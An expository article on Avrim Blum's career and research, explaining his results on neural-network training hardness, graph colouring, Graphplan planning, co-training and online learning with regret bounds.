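# Avrim Blum: career, research and doctoral students, from MIT to the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago

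## MIT and the doctorate under Ron Rivest, to 1991

Avrim Blum, born in Boston in 1966, is a theoretical computer scientist who works on algorithms and the mathematical theory of machine learning. He is chief academic officer and interim president of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a small graduate institute for computer science on the University of Chicago campus. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1992 to 2017. His parents, Manuel and Lenore Blum, are also computer scientists.

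According to TTIC, Blum earned a bachelor's degree in 1987, a master's in 1989 and a doctorate in 1991, all from MIT. Ron Rivest, who supervised the doctorate, is best known as one of the three inventors of the 1977 public-key encryption scheme RSA, but he also worked on the theory of machine learning, then a young subject. Blum's main results from these years concern training a very small neural network and colouring a graph, two problems that probably have no fast exact solution.

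### Fast algorithms, hard problems and learning from examples

Theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size n of the input. They call it fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as $n^3$. For n = 100, $n^3$ is a million steps, whereas a search through all $2^{100}$ combinations would take impractically long.

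NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because every problem in NP can be translated into any one of them in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most theorists believe that none exists, written P ≠ NP. To show that a new problem is this hard, one translates a known NP-complete problem into it, which is called a reduction. "NP-hard" describes any problem at least this hard, whether or not it has a yes-or-no answer.

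An approximation algorithm is a fast method that gives a solution provably within a stated factor of the best one. For example, vertex cover is the problem of choosing as few points of a network as possible so that every link has at least one end chosen. A simple method picks a link with neither end chosen, chooses both ends, and repeats until no such link remains. Any cover must contain at least one end of each link picked, so the method never chooses more than twice the minimum number of points.

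In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner sees random labelled examples and must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. The sample complexity is the number of examples this takes. Suppose the right rule is in a list of H candidates. A candidate with error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so the chance that any such candidate agrees with all m examples is at most $He^{-\varepsilon m}$. This bound falls to δ once m reaches $(\ln H + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. With a million candidates, 5% error and 99% confidence, 369 examples are enough.

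Getting enough examples, then, is often easy, and any candidate that fits all of them will do. The main difficulty can be finding one quickly, and Blum and Rivest studied this problem for neural networks.

### Training a three-node network

Stephen Judd showed in 1987 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given neural network has weights that fit a given set of examples. His hard cases were irregular networks whose number of hidden nodes grew with the number of inputs. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest proved that the problem is also NP-complete for nearly the simplest network with a hidden layer.

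Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1. All the inputs feed the same two hidden nodes, which feed one output node. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The problem is to decide, given a list of positive and negative examples no longer than a fixed multiple of n, whether any weights and thresholds make the network classify every example correctly.

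The examples are corners of an n-dimensional cube, and each hidden node cuts the cube with a plane. The two planes make four regions, and the output node's input shows only which region a point is in. Because the output node is also a threshold node, it cannot separate two opposite regions from the other two. The network can therefore fit the examples only if one plane separates the positives from the negatives, or if two planes isolate all the positives, or all the negatives, in one region.

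The reduction starts from set splitting, the NP-complete problem of dividing a set of elements into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls wholly into one group. Blum and Rivest turn each instance into training examples. The origin gets the label "+". Each element gets a "−" at the corner with a single 1 in its position, and each listed subset gets a "+" at the corner with 1s in its members' positions. With three elements and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negatives are 100, 010 and 001, and the positives are 000, 110 and 011.

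A valid split here is {2} against {1, 3}. The plane $3x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 = -\tfrac12$ cuts off only 010, the plane $-x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 = -\tfrac12$ cuts off 100 and 001, and all the positives stay on the origin's side of both. The same construction works for any valid split. Conversely, if two such planes exist, each element can be put in the group of a plane that cuts off its corner. If a listed subset fell wholly into one group, that group's plane would cut off every member's corner, so the weighted sum at each would be below the same negative number. The weighted sum at the subset's own corner is the total of these, so it would be below that number too. But the subset's corner is positive and has to stay on the origin's side. Six further examples in three extra dimensions rule out the other ways the output node could succeed.

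So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time training method finds perfect weights for this network whenever they exist. The theorem also applies to PAC learning. If a fast learner always returned a network of this shape, one could run it on random draws from a list of m examples and require an error below 1/m, which would force it to fit the whole list. Such a learner would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

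Engineers now train networks with billions of weights every day, which is consistent with the theorem because it concerns the worst case. Any fast method fails on some training sets, but nothing implies that photographs or English sentences resemble those sets. The theorem also fixes the architecture at three nodes and requires a perfect fit, whereas an engineer can enlarge the network and accept a small error. Blum and Rivest stated that a different network or input encoding might make a hard training problem easy, and they gave an example. Training remains NP-complete for a variant of the network whose output node computes "exactly one of the two" (with inputs that may take three values). But a single threshold node can classify any data that this variant can if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming trains that node in polynomial time.

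They guessed that the theorem also holds for smooth node functions such as sigmoids, but left the question open. Later researchers proved hardness for several continuous functions. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that the general problem of reaching a given total error is, again in the worst case, exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than anything in NP.

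### The thesis: colouring with too many colours

Blum's thesis, *Algorithms for Approximate Graph Coloring*, is about finding approximate solutions to a problem that is hard to solve exactly. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A colouring gives each vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Checking whether two colours are enough is easy, because once one vertex is coloured, its neighbours must take the other colour, and so on. Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete, as Meijer (2023) recounts in *3-Coloring in Time O\*(1.3217^n)*. In the approximate version, the graph is guaranteed to have a 3-colouring, and the goal is a fast algorithm that uses as few colours as possible without being given that 3-colouring.

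Avi Wigderson gave the first good answer in 1982. Deguchi, Yoneda and colleagues (2026), in *An $O(n^{0.1537})$-Coloring Algorithm for 3-Colorable Graphs*, trace the line of work back to his observation that the neighbours of any vertex need only two colours, since the vertex uses the third. Suppose the graph has n = 10,000 vertices, so √n = 100. As long as some vertex has at least 100 uncoloured neighbours, the algorithm colours those neighbours with two new colours and removes them. Each round removes at least 100 vertices, so there are at most 100 rounds and 200 colours. Every remaining vertex then has at most 99 remaining neighbours, so 100 more colours are enough to colour the rest one by one, giving each vertex a colour that none of its neighbours has. The total is at most 300 colours, or 3√n.

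Blum was the first to improve on this, in 1989, by looking two steps away from a vertex instead of one and by allowing more ways of making headway. Say the target is about $n^{\alpha}$ colours. Deguchi and colleagues list three moves that Blum counted as progress:

- Find an independent set (vertices with no edges among them) of about $n^{1-\alpha}$ vertices. It takes one new colour, and about $n^{\alpha}$ such sets exhaust the graph.
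- Find a smaller independent set S with at most about $n^{\alpha}|S|$ neighbours. The algorithm puts S aside, ignores its neighbours for the moment and continues; the sets put aside have no edges between them and add up to a large independent set.
- Find two vertices that have the same colour in every 3-colouring, and merge them.

The algorithm makes progress whenever two vertices x and y share a set S of about $n^{1-2\alpha}$ neighbours. If x and y differ in colour in some 3-colouring, all of S has the third colour, so S is independent and its neighbours need only two colours. If there are at least $n^{1-\alpha}$ of those neighbours, 2-colouring them yields a large independent set, and if there are fewer, S is itself an independent set with few neighbours. If S contains an edge, or its neighbours have no 2-colouring, x and y must have the same colour in every 3-colouring, so the algorithm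 merges them.

The algorithm can get stuck only where no two vertices share that many neighbours, and there each vertex v has many vertices two steps away. Each vertex has at least $n^{\alpha}$ neighbours, because a vertex with fewer would count as a small set S on its own. About $n^{2\alpha}$ edges therefore lead onward from the neighbours of v, and fewer than $n^{1-2\alpha}$ of them reach any one vertex. So at least $n^{4\alpha-1}$ vertices lie two steps from v.

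For a suitable v, nearly half of those vertices have the same colour. Suppose red is the colour whose vertices have the most edges in total. Then at least half of the edge-ends at green and blue vertices lead to red ones. If v is red, all its neighbours are green or blue, and typically about half of their edges go to red vertices. Making this precise requires sorting vertices by their number of edges, which introduces logarithmic factors. Because the colouring is unknown, the algorithm tries every v. The red vertices are independent, so the others form a vertex cover of little more than half the set. The simple factor-2 method for finding a cover might return the whole set, which would be useless. Blum used a slightly better method, with factor 2 − (log log n)/(log n), which leaves out a small share of the vertices. Those vertices form an independent set, as vertices outside a cover always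 do. This is progress if $n^{4\alpha-1}$ is at least $n^{1-\alpha}$, which gives α = 2/5.

In 1990 Blum improved the case in which the edges between the first and second neighbourhoods are dense, which lowered the exponent to 3/8. For 10,000 vertices, $n^{3/8}$ is about 32, compared with 100 for √n, but the logarithmic factors can easily cancel out that difference, so the gain is certain only for very large graphs.

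### Where the problem stands

In 1994 David Karger, Rajeev Motwani and Madhu Sudan applied semidefinite programming, an optimisation method, to assign each vertex a vector so that the vectors of adjacent vertices point at least 120 degrees apart. They used these vectors to find large independent sets, which gives a colouring with about $\Delta^{1/3}$ colours when no vertex has more than Δ neighbours. This method works best on sparse graphs, while Blum's 1990 method works best on dense ones, where it needs about $(n/\Delta)^{3/5}$ colours. Blum and Karger combined the two in 1997. The two bounds are equal at $\Delta = n^{9/14}$, which gives about $n^{3/14}$ colours. Later work has mostly improved one method or the other. Among purely combinatorial methods, Blum's exponent of 3/8 remained the best for 22 years, until Kawarabayashi and Thorup lowered it to 4/11 in *Combinatorial coloring of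 3-colorable graphs* (2012).

| Year | Algorithm by | Exponent | $n^{\text{exponent}}$ for a million vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Wigderson | 1/2 | 1,000 |
| 1989 | Blum | 2/5 | 251 |
| 1990 | Blum | 3/8 | 178 |
| 1994 | Karger, Motwani and Sudan | 1/4 | 32 |
| 1997 | Blum and Karger | 3/14 | 19 |
| 2026 | Deguchi and colleagues | 0.1537 | 8 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it compares the bounds but does not predict actual numbers of colours. The exponent was 0.1975 at the start of 2026, and a paper in February lowered it to 0.1954. Four preprints between 27 September and 2 October then reduced it to as little as 0.1653, and Deguchi and colleagues reached 0.1537 later in October.

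Progress on the opposite question, how many colours a fast algorithm must use, was much slower. Until 2026 theorists knew only that five colours are too few unless P = NP. On 6 October that year OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. In a unique game, each point of a network needs a label, and a rule on each link makes the label at one end determine the label at the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies almost all the rules from games in which every labelling fails almost all of them.

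This does not settle the colouring problem, which promises a 3-colouring with no bad edge. It is easy to find out whether any labelling satisfies every rule of a unique game, by trying each label at one point and following the links. The conjecture can therefore hold only for games that are nearly satisfiable. A reduction from those games lacks what theorists call perfect completeness, because it yields graphs that are only nearly 3-colourable.

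Three MIT researchers, Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), proved hardness for fully satisfiable games in which a label at one end leaves up to four choices at the other, in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*. Together with earlier work linking such games to colouring, this shows that for every fixed k, it is NP-hard to colour a 3-colourable graph with k colours, the result that Blum's problem had lacked. The researchers state that the mathematical ideas are their own and that they used ChatGPT for polishing and proofreading. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports in *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* that rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Minzer on 11 September. The team's paper appeared three days later in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive. *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow's (2026) catalogue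 of OpenAI's release, separately lists "Perfect completeness for 2-to-1 games", a stricter case, and "Hardness of coloring three-colorable graphs".

No fast algorithm can always succeed with a constant number of colours unless P = NP. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, Fei and colleagues also rule out a number of colours that grows extremely slowly with n, as a logarithm iterated perhaps ten times. The limit for fast algorithms lies somewhere between that and $n^{0.1537}$, but neither their theorem nor the Unique Games proof determines where.

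## First years at Carnegie Mellon, 1992–1998: Graphplan and co-training

Blum moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh soon after his doctorate. TTIC and Blum's own web page date his faculty post from 1992, but a 2002 Carnegie Mellon News article, *Manuel Blum is Elected to Prestigious National Academy of Sciences*, put him on the theory faculty "since 1991". He may have arrived late in 1991 and started formally the next year.

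Two early-career awards, a National Young Investigator grant from the National Science Foundation and a Sloan Research Fellowship, supported Blum's first years at Carnegie Mellon. He held both by December 1995, when *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1995) acknowledged them. The report describes Graphplan, a program that works out which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal.

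Blum and Merrick Furst, then also a professor at Carnegie Mellon, were theorists who wanted to work with the university's artificial intelligence researchers. According to Georgia Tech's *Finding a Novel Approach* (2017), they asked what the biggest problem was and were told it was planning. A robot told to build a tower of blocks would explore every combination of moves. The researchers were trying to fix this with rules drawn from human planning, such as not undoing earlier work, and hoped the two theorists would make the rules more effective. Blum and Furst instead dropped the rules and changed how the problem was represented. Furst recalled their colleagues' reaction: "Oh, but you're not allowed to do it that way."

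### Facts, actions and exclusions

Graphplan takes problems in the style of STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. Each problem lists objects, the facts that hold at the start, the facts that should hold at the end, and the available kinds of action. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others.

In the journal version of their paper, Blum and Furst (1997) use the example of a rocket R and two pieces of cargo, A and B. All three start at place L, and the goal is to get A and B to place P. Loading A requires A and R to be in the same place. It adds the fact "A in R" and deletes "A at L". Moving the rocket changes its location and uses up its fuel. Unloading puts the cargo down wherever the rocket is.

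A planning graph is a layered record of which facts could hold and which actions could happen at each time step. The first level contains the starting facts, the next contains the actions possible at time 1, the next contains the facts that could hold at time 2, and so on. Every fact also has a "no-op", a dummy action that carries it forward unchanged. A level can contain actions that could never happen together, so Graphplan marks pairs as mutually exclusive by three rules:

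- Two actions exclude each other if one deletes a precondition or an added fact of the other.
- Two actions exclude each other if they have preconditions that exclude each other at the preceding fact level.
- Two facts exclude each other if every action that produces one excludes every action that produces the other.

An action enters the graph only if all its preconditions appear at the preceding level and no two of them exclude each other.

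### The rocket problem in three steps

At time 1 the possible actions, besides the no-ops, are loading A, loading B and moving to P. Moving cannot happen at the same time as either loading, because it deletes "R at L", which loading requires. Seven facts could hold at time 2, namely the four starting facts (A, B and R at L, and R has fuel) plus "A in R", "B in R" and "R at P". But "A in R" and "R at P" cannot both hold then, because they can only come from loading A and moving, which exclude each other. Unloading A at P requires both facts, so the graph cannot include it yet.

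The same seven facts appear at time 3, with fewer exclusions. The rocket can now load A at time 1 and move at time 2 while a no-op preserves "A in R". Unloading at P is therefore possible at time 3, and both goals appear at the next level.

Graphplan then searches backward from the goals. It chooses the two unloading actions, whose preconditions become the new goals: "A in R", "B in R" and "R at P", all at time 3. For "R at P" it might first try the no-op, meaning the rocket had left at time 1. That would rule out every way of getting A into the rocket, so Graphplan backs up and chooses the move at time 2. It uses no-ops to keep the cargo loaded during that step and chooses the two loading actions at time 1. The resulting plan loads both pieces, moves the rocket and unloads both pieces, using five actions in three time steps. Actions within a step can happen in any order.

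Graphplan extends the graph by one time step, searches it, and extends it again if the search fails. Because it tries every length in turn, the first plan it finds has the fewest possible time steps. It also stores each set of goals it has proved unreachable by a given time, so it never repeats that search.

Without a further test, this loop would run forever on an impossible problem. Facts never disappear from later levels, and exclusions between them never return, so the graph eventually stops changing. If a goal is still missing then, or two goals still exclude each other, no plan exists. Some impossible problems pass this check. For example, if block A must be on B, B on C, and C on A, any two of the goals are achievable together but all three are not. Graphplan therefore also counts the stored unreachable sets at the level where the graph stopped changing. If the count stays the same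 from one round to the next, it reports that there is no plan. Blum and Furst proved that this answer is always right.

### Quick to build, sometimes slow to search

The graph stays small because it lists individual facts, whereas ordinary search works through whole states of the world, which are combinations of facts. Suppose there are n objects, p starting facts and m kinds of action, each with at most k slots for objects and at most ℓ added facts. The slots in each kind of action can be filled in at most $n^k$ ways, so a level has at most $mn^k$ actions besides the no-ops, and at most $p + m\ell n^k$ facts. Since k is a small constant (three in the rocket problem), the graph's size is polynomial. Marking the exclusions also takes polynomial time, because the rules only compare pairs.

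Blum and Furst also tested a larger version with two rockets, three cities and a varying number of pieces of cargo. Its graph had 150 nodes for two pieces and 37 more for each additional piece, or 446 for ten. Each piece can be in any of the three cities or either rocket, so ten pieces alone have $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, possible arrangements.

The backward search has no such bound. If ten goals each have three possible actions, a single level has 59,049 combinations, and each can lead to further choices at the level before. STRIPS planning is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include all of NP, so if a planner always ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

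Exclusions cut off combinations early, but they only cover pairs, and the rules do not find every excluded pair. Finding them all can be as hard as planning itself. Graphplan can be quite slow even on the easy problem of visiting every point of a network in which all points are linked. After two steps any two points could both have been visited, so no exclusions remain between these goals, and Graphplan has to search to establish that visiting many points takes many steps. For such cases, Blum and Furst added an optional rule that any plan needs at least n steps if no two of n unmet goals can be achieved in the same step.

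### The comparison with Prodigy and UCPOP

Blum and Furst compared Graphplan with two well-known planners of the time: Prodigy, which puts its actions in a definite order as it searches, and UCPOP, which leaves the order open for as long as possible. Graphplan was much faster than both on the two-rocket problem. Once its plan includes unloading one piece of cargo from the first rocket in Paris and another from the second in New York, the exclusions force all the remaining choices.

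A harder test problem was to change a flat tyre and put the tools away, which takes at least 12 time steps and 19 actions. For two further sets of problems, Blum and Furst compared Graphplan's times with those Srinivasan and Howe published in 1995 for several UCPOP-type planning methods.

| Problem | Graphplan | Other planners |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tyre | 1.1 to 1.3 seconds | Prodigy and UCPOP: no plan within 10 minutes |
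| Monkey and bananas (three problems) | 0.7, 3.4 and 2.8 seconds | Mostly about 90 seconds on average |
| Refrigerator repair (two problems) | 4.0 and 11.3 seconds | 30 to 300 seconds |

The times are not strictly comparable, because Graphplan was written in C and the other planners in Lisp, which favoured Graphplan. Blum and Furst partly compensated by running Prodigy and UCPOP on a faster computer with more memory, and the programming language cannot explain a difference between one second and ten minutes. The flat-tyre result also depends on the order in which the problem lists its goals. In some other orders, Prodigy and UCPOP succeeded much more quickly, while Graphplan's time hardly changed.

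One of the monkey problems has no solution, and Graphplan stopped on it without searching because two goals still excluded each other when the graph stopped changing. Blum and Furst attributed most of the program's speed to the exclusions. They ranked the use of parallel actions second, because it keeps the graph short, and the storing of unreachable goals third.

Graphplan could not handle actions that created new objects or actions whose effects were not known in advance, such as painting everything in a room red. Its guarantee of finding a shortest plan could also make a problem harder to solve. People usually solve sliding-tile puzzles, for example, by a methodical routine that wastes moves, which is far easier than finding the shortest solution.

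### How later planners used the graph

Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, gave up that guarantee and used Graphplan to guide a different search. FF searches forward from the starting state for actions that bring it closer to the goal. To estimate the distance to the goal, it ignores everything that actions delete, runs Graphplan on this easier problem, and counts the actions in the resulting plan. Without deletions, actions don't interfere with each other, so no exclusions arise and Graphplan's backward search never has to backtrack. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that Graphplan therefore solves the easier problem in polynomial time, which makes it fast enough to run at every state.

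In the problem with one rocket, the easier version needs the same five actions as the real one, so the estimate is exact. But if A had to go to P and B to a third place, FF would estimate six actions even though no plan exists. The rocket keeps its fuel in the easier version and can fly to both places, while the real rocket has fuel for only one flight. When its quick method fails, FF uses a slower, complete search. At a planning competition in 2000, FF outperformed all the other fully automatic systems.

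The journal *Artificial Intelligence* gave Blum and Furst's paper its Classic Paper Award in 2017. In the citation, the journal acknowledged that the algorithm itself "did not prevail", but credited its ideas with inspiring both heuristic search, used by FF, and the translation of planning problems into logical formulas for general-purpose solvers.

### Co-training: two views of a web page

Blum's other well-known paper from these years is about learning when few examples have labels. Suppose a program has to recognise the home pages of university courses. In the late 1990s it could collect any number of web pages automatically, but a person had to read each one to label it. Unlabelled examples have no obvious use in PAC learning, since a candidate rule can't be checked against them.

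In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998), Blum and Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, found a use for unlabelled examples when each example has two "views". One view of a web page is the words on the page, and the other is the words in the links that point to it from other pages. Blum and Mitchell assumed that either view would be enough to classify the page, given enough labelled examples. The correct rules for the two views must then agree on every page, so if a rule for one view and a rule for the other disagree on an unlabelled page, at least one of them is wrong.

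A learner that only memorises shows how this reduces the number of labels needed. Two pages with identical text must have the same label, even if different links point to them. Any page whose link words match those of either page must also have that label. Unlabelled pages therefore form groups that must share a label, so labelling one page labels its whole group. Suppose each view has N possible values, half of them belonging to course pages, and all permitted combinations are equally likely. With one view, the learner needs a number of labels proportional to N. With two views, roughly N log N unlabelled pages connect everything into two groups, and the learner needs only one label in each.

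Real pages rarely have identical text, so the practical algorithm trains two classifiers that can generalise, each using a single view. Both are first trained on the few labelled pages and then applied to a pool of 75 unlabelled ones. Each classifier labels the one page it most confidently classifies as a course page and the three it most confidently classifies as something else. The algorithm adds these pages to the training set, refills the pool and retrains both classifiers, repeating the process 30 times. A page with an obvious link can thus add new words to the page-text classifier's training data, which help it find course pages whose links are less obvious.

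Co-training had a forerunner in David Yarowsky's 1995 work on words with several meanings, such as "plant". Yarowsky used the fact that such a word usually keeps one meaning throughout a document. Blum and Mitchell treated the document as one view and the neighbouring words as the other. In 2008 the International Conference on Machine Learning honoured their paper in a session titled *10 Year Best Paper*.

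### The course-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell tested the algorithm on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. People had already labelled all the pages, and 22% were course home pages. In each of five runs, Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 random pages for testing and used the other 788 for training. The algorithm received labels for only 12 of the training pages (three course pages and nine others) and used the remaining 776 without labels.

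Both classifiers used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A third classifier combined the two by multiplying their probabilities. The table shows the average percentage of test pages each classifier got wrong.

| Training | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

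The combined classifier's errors fell from about 29 pages in 263 to about 13. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error of 22%. The link classifier improved little, perhaps because links contain so few words. Blum and Mitchell cautioned that they had tried only one data set and one task, and that further experiments were needed to establish what caused the improvement. For instance, a single classifier that labelled extra pages for itself might also have improved, but they did not report testing this.

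### The theorem and the independence assumption

Blum and Mitchell also proved that co-training can work under a strong assumption called conditional independence. Among course pages, knowing the words on a page must not help predict the words in links to it, and the same must hold among all other pages. If the learner also has a weak predictor based on one view, and the rule for the other view can be learned even when some labels are randomly wrong, it can reach any desired accuracy using only that predictor and unlabelled pages.

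The proof uses the clue as an unreliable label. In an example from Blum's lecture slides at TTIC, the word "syllabus" appears on a third of course pages and a sixth of other pages. A program that labels pages with the word as course pages, and all the rest as other pages, mislabels two thirds of the course pages and a sixth of the others. Independence means that these mistakes are random with respect to the link words.

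The two error rates add up to 5/6, and Blum and Mitchell showed that any total below 1 is good enough. The program can switch a random third of its negative labels to positive. It then mislabels 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the course pages, and 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9 of the others. The rates are now equal and below one half, so most pages of each kind are labeled correctly. Given enough pages, a learner that tolerates random errors can find the right rule for the links.

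The obvious objection is that the two views are rarely independent. For example, a course page that mentions "algorithms" is more likely than other course pages to have that word in its links. Blum and Mitchell first called the assumption "somewhat plausible", because different people usually write a page and the links to it, but added that their own theorem made it seem less plausible. If the views were independent, unlabelled data alone would narrow the possible rules to the right one, its exact opposite, and the two that give every page the same answer, but real data seldom narrow them that far.

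The theorem also needs only one round of training, whereas the algorithm in the experiment repeatedly adds the pages it is most confident about to its training data. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) gave an error bound closer to practice, which justifies labelling only the confident cases and seeking agreement between the two classifiers.

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. Maria-Florina Balcan was one of Blum's doctoral students. Take any set of page texts and any set of link texts that the two classifiers might confidently recognise as belonging to course pages. The condition, called expansion, requires that among course pages

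$$\Pr(\text{exactly one recognises the page}) \ge \varepsilon \cdot \min\{\Pr(\text{both do}),\ \Pr(\text{neither does})\}$$

for some fixed ε > 0. Pages that only one classifier recognises are the ones from which the other can learn. Suppose each classifier recognises 10% of course pages. Under independence, both would recognise 1% and exactly one would recognise 18%. With ε = 0.1, expansion requires only 0.1%.

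Balcan and colleagues proved that repeated co-training succeeds under this condition. Each round may add only a little, which explains why the practical algorithm needs many. They also showed that some such condition is necessary. If the course pages of two departments shared no words in either view, a learner that started with one department could not extend what it learned to the other. The proof makes a weaker assumption about the data but needs stronger learners, which can learn from course pages alone and do not confidently accept a wrong page. The naive Bayes classifiers in the 1998 experiment were not guaranteed to meet these requirements.

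## Carnegie Mellon to 2017: online learning, data privacy and doctoral students

PAC learning and the theory of co-training both assume that examples come at random from a fixed source. In the 1990s Blum also took up online learning, in which an algorithm makes a series of predictions or decisions and receives the outcome after each one. Online learning requires no assumptions about where the outcomes come from, and an opponent might even be choosing them.

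### Sixteen advisers

Suppose a learner has to predict each day whether it will rain, and 16 advisers each answer yes or no. No method can guarantee good predictions if all the advisers are bad, but the weighted-majority method of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth does nearly as well as whichever adviser turns out to be best. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. Each day, the learner adds up the weights behind each answer, predicts the answer with the larger total, and then halves the weight of every adviser who was wrong.

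The total weight starts at 16. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong answer, so the halving removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, at most $16(3/4)^M$ remains. If the best adviser has been wrong 10 times, that adviser alone still has a weight of $(1/2)^{10}$. Therefore

$$(1/2)^{10} \le 16\,(3/4)^M, \quad\text{so}\quad M \le \frac{10 + \log_2 16}{\log_2(4/3)} \approx 33.7.$$

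The learner makes at most 33 mistakes, however long the forecasts continue. If there are n advisers and the best one makes m mistakes, the bound is $2.41(m + \log_2 n)$. The bound grows slowly as advisers are added, reaching only 48 with 1,024 of them.

The factor of 2.41 is a more serious weakness. If the best adviser is wrong on 30% of days, the learner can be wrong on 72% under this bound, which is worse than tossing a coin. Littlestone and Warmuth's second version follows one adviser chosen at random, with probability proportional to weight, so an opponent can no longer exploit near-ties. In the example with 16 advisers, this lowers the bound to 19.4 mistakes on average. A milder penalty than halving brings the factor arbitrarily close to 1, but increases the fixed number of extra mistakes allowed at the start.

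Theorists usually state such guarantees in terms of regret, which is how much worse the learner did than the best fixed alternative in hindsight. Blum and Mansour prove in their textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* that the expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln n}$ if the learner adjusts the penalty to the number of rounds T. With n = 16 advisers, the learner is expected to make at most 333 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds, or about 3%, and about 0.3% in a million rounds.

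Blum credited both versions to Littlestone and Warmuth in his survey *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* (1998). He wrote it to connect learning theory with the study of online algorithms. Researchers in that field design, for example, rules that an operating system can use to manage memory without knowing what programs will request next. Blum pointed out that the system could treat several rules as advisers and learn which to follow.

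### Predicting meetings

Blum also tested these methods on real data. Tom Mitchell, his co-author on co-training, had built Calendar Apprentice (CAP), a program that suggested a place, length, starting time and day for each new meeting. Every night CAP built a decision tree from the latest 180 events. In *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (1997), Blum ran two online methods on 1,685 events from two years of Mitchell's calendar and 554 events from a second person's.

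The first method was weighted majority, with one adviser for each pair of features, such as the type of event and the position of the people attending. Each adviser looked up the last five events with the same two values and predicted the most common outcome. The second was Blum's variant of Littlestone's earlier Winnow algorithm. It uses "specialists" that abstain unless their two conditions hold, for example that the event is a meeting and the other person is a graduate student. A specialist loses half its weight when it is wrong. When it is right, it gains weight only if the overall prediction was wrong. Blum found that rewarding every correct prediction made the program less accurate, because the method needs to promote specialists that are right when the majority is wrong.

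| Percentage correct | CAP | Weighted majority | Blum's Winnow variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell: location | 64 | 70 | 75 |
| Mitchell: duration | 63 | 64 | 71 |
| Mitchell: starting time | 34 | 39 | 51 |
| Mitchell: day of the week | 50 | 56 | 57 |
| Mitchell: average | 53 | 57 | 63 |
| Second person: average | 43 | 58 | 62 |

Part of Winnow's lead came from learning after every event instead of overnight. When Blum let it update only once a day, its averages fell to 59% and 56%, which still beat CAP. In theory, irrelevant features should do Winnow little harm. CAP's designers had selected 11 to 16 features for each task, and when Blum gave Winnow 34, its averages rose slightly. The test covered only two calendars, but it included the kind of change that online methods should handle well. Accuracy dropped at the start of a semester, when Mitchell's habits changed, and then recovered.

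### From external to swap regret

Doing as well as the best single adviser can be a low standard. Suppose a commuter has three routes and takes A on the first 50 days and B on the next 50. Traffic causes an hour's delay each day on every route except C in the first period and B in the second, so the commuter loses 50 hours. Always taking B or always taking C would also have lost 50 hours, and always taking A would have lost 100, so the commuter has no regret in the usual sense, called external regret. But taking C every time the commuter took A would have saved all 50 hours.

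Swap regret measures this kind of missed opportunity. Let $p_i^t$ be the probability with which the learner chooses action i in round t, and let $\ell_i^t$ be that action's loss, between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{external regret} = \max_j \sum_{t}\sum_{i} p_i^t(\ell_i^t - \ell_j^t), \qquad \text{swap regret} = \sum_{i} \max_j \sum_{t} p_i^t(\ell_i^t - \ell_j^t).$$

External regret compares the learner with one replacement for everything it did, while swap regret allows a different replacement j for each action i.

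Algorithms with low swap regret already existed when Blum and Yishay Mansour, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, began working on the problem. *From External to Internal Regret* (2007) showed how to build such an algorithm from any learner with low external regret. For N actions, the method runs N copies of that learner. Copy i handles the rounds in which the combined learner plays action i, and must ensure that no fixed replacement for action i would have done much better in those rounds.

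In each round, copy i recommends action j with probability $q_{i,j}$. The combined learner then finds probabilities p for which

$$p_j = \sum_i p_i\, q_{i,j} \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Such probabilities always exist and are easy to compute. With them, choosing an action directly from p is equivalent to choosing copy i with probability $p_i$ and following its recommendation. After the round, copy i receives the losses of all the actions, multiplied by $p_i$.

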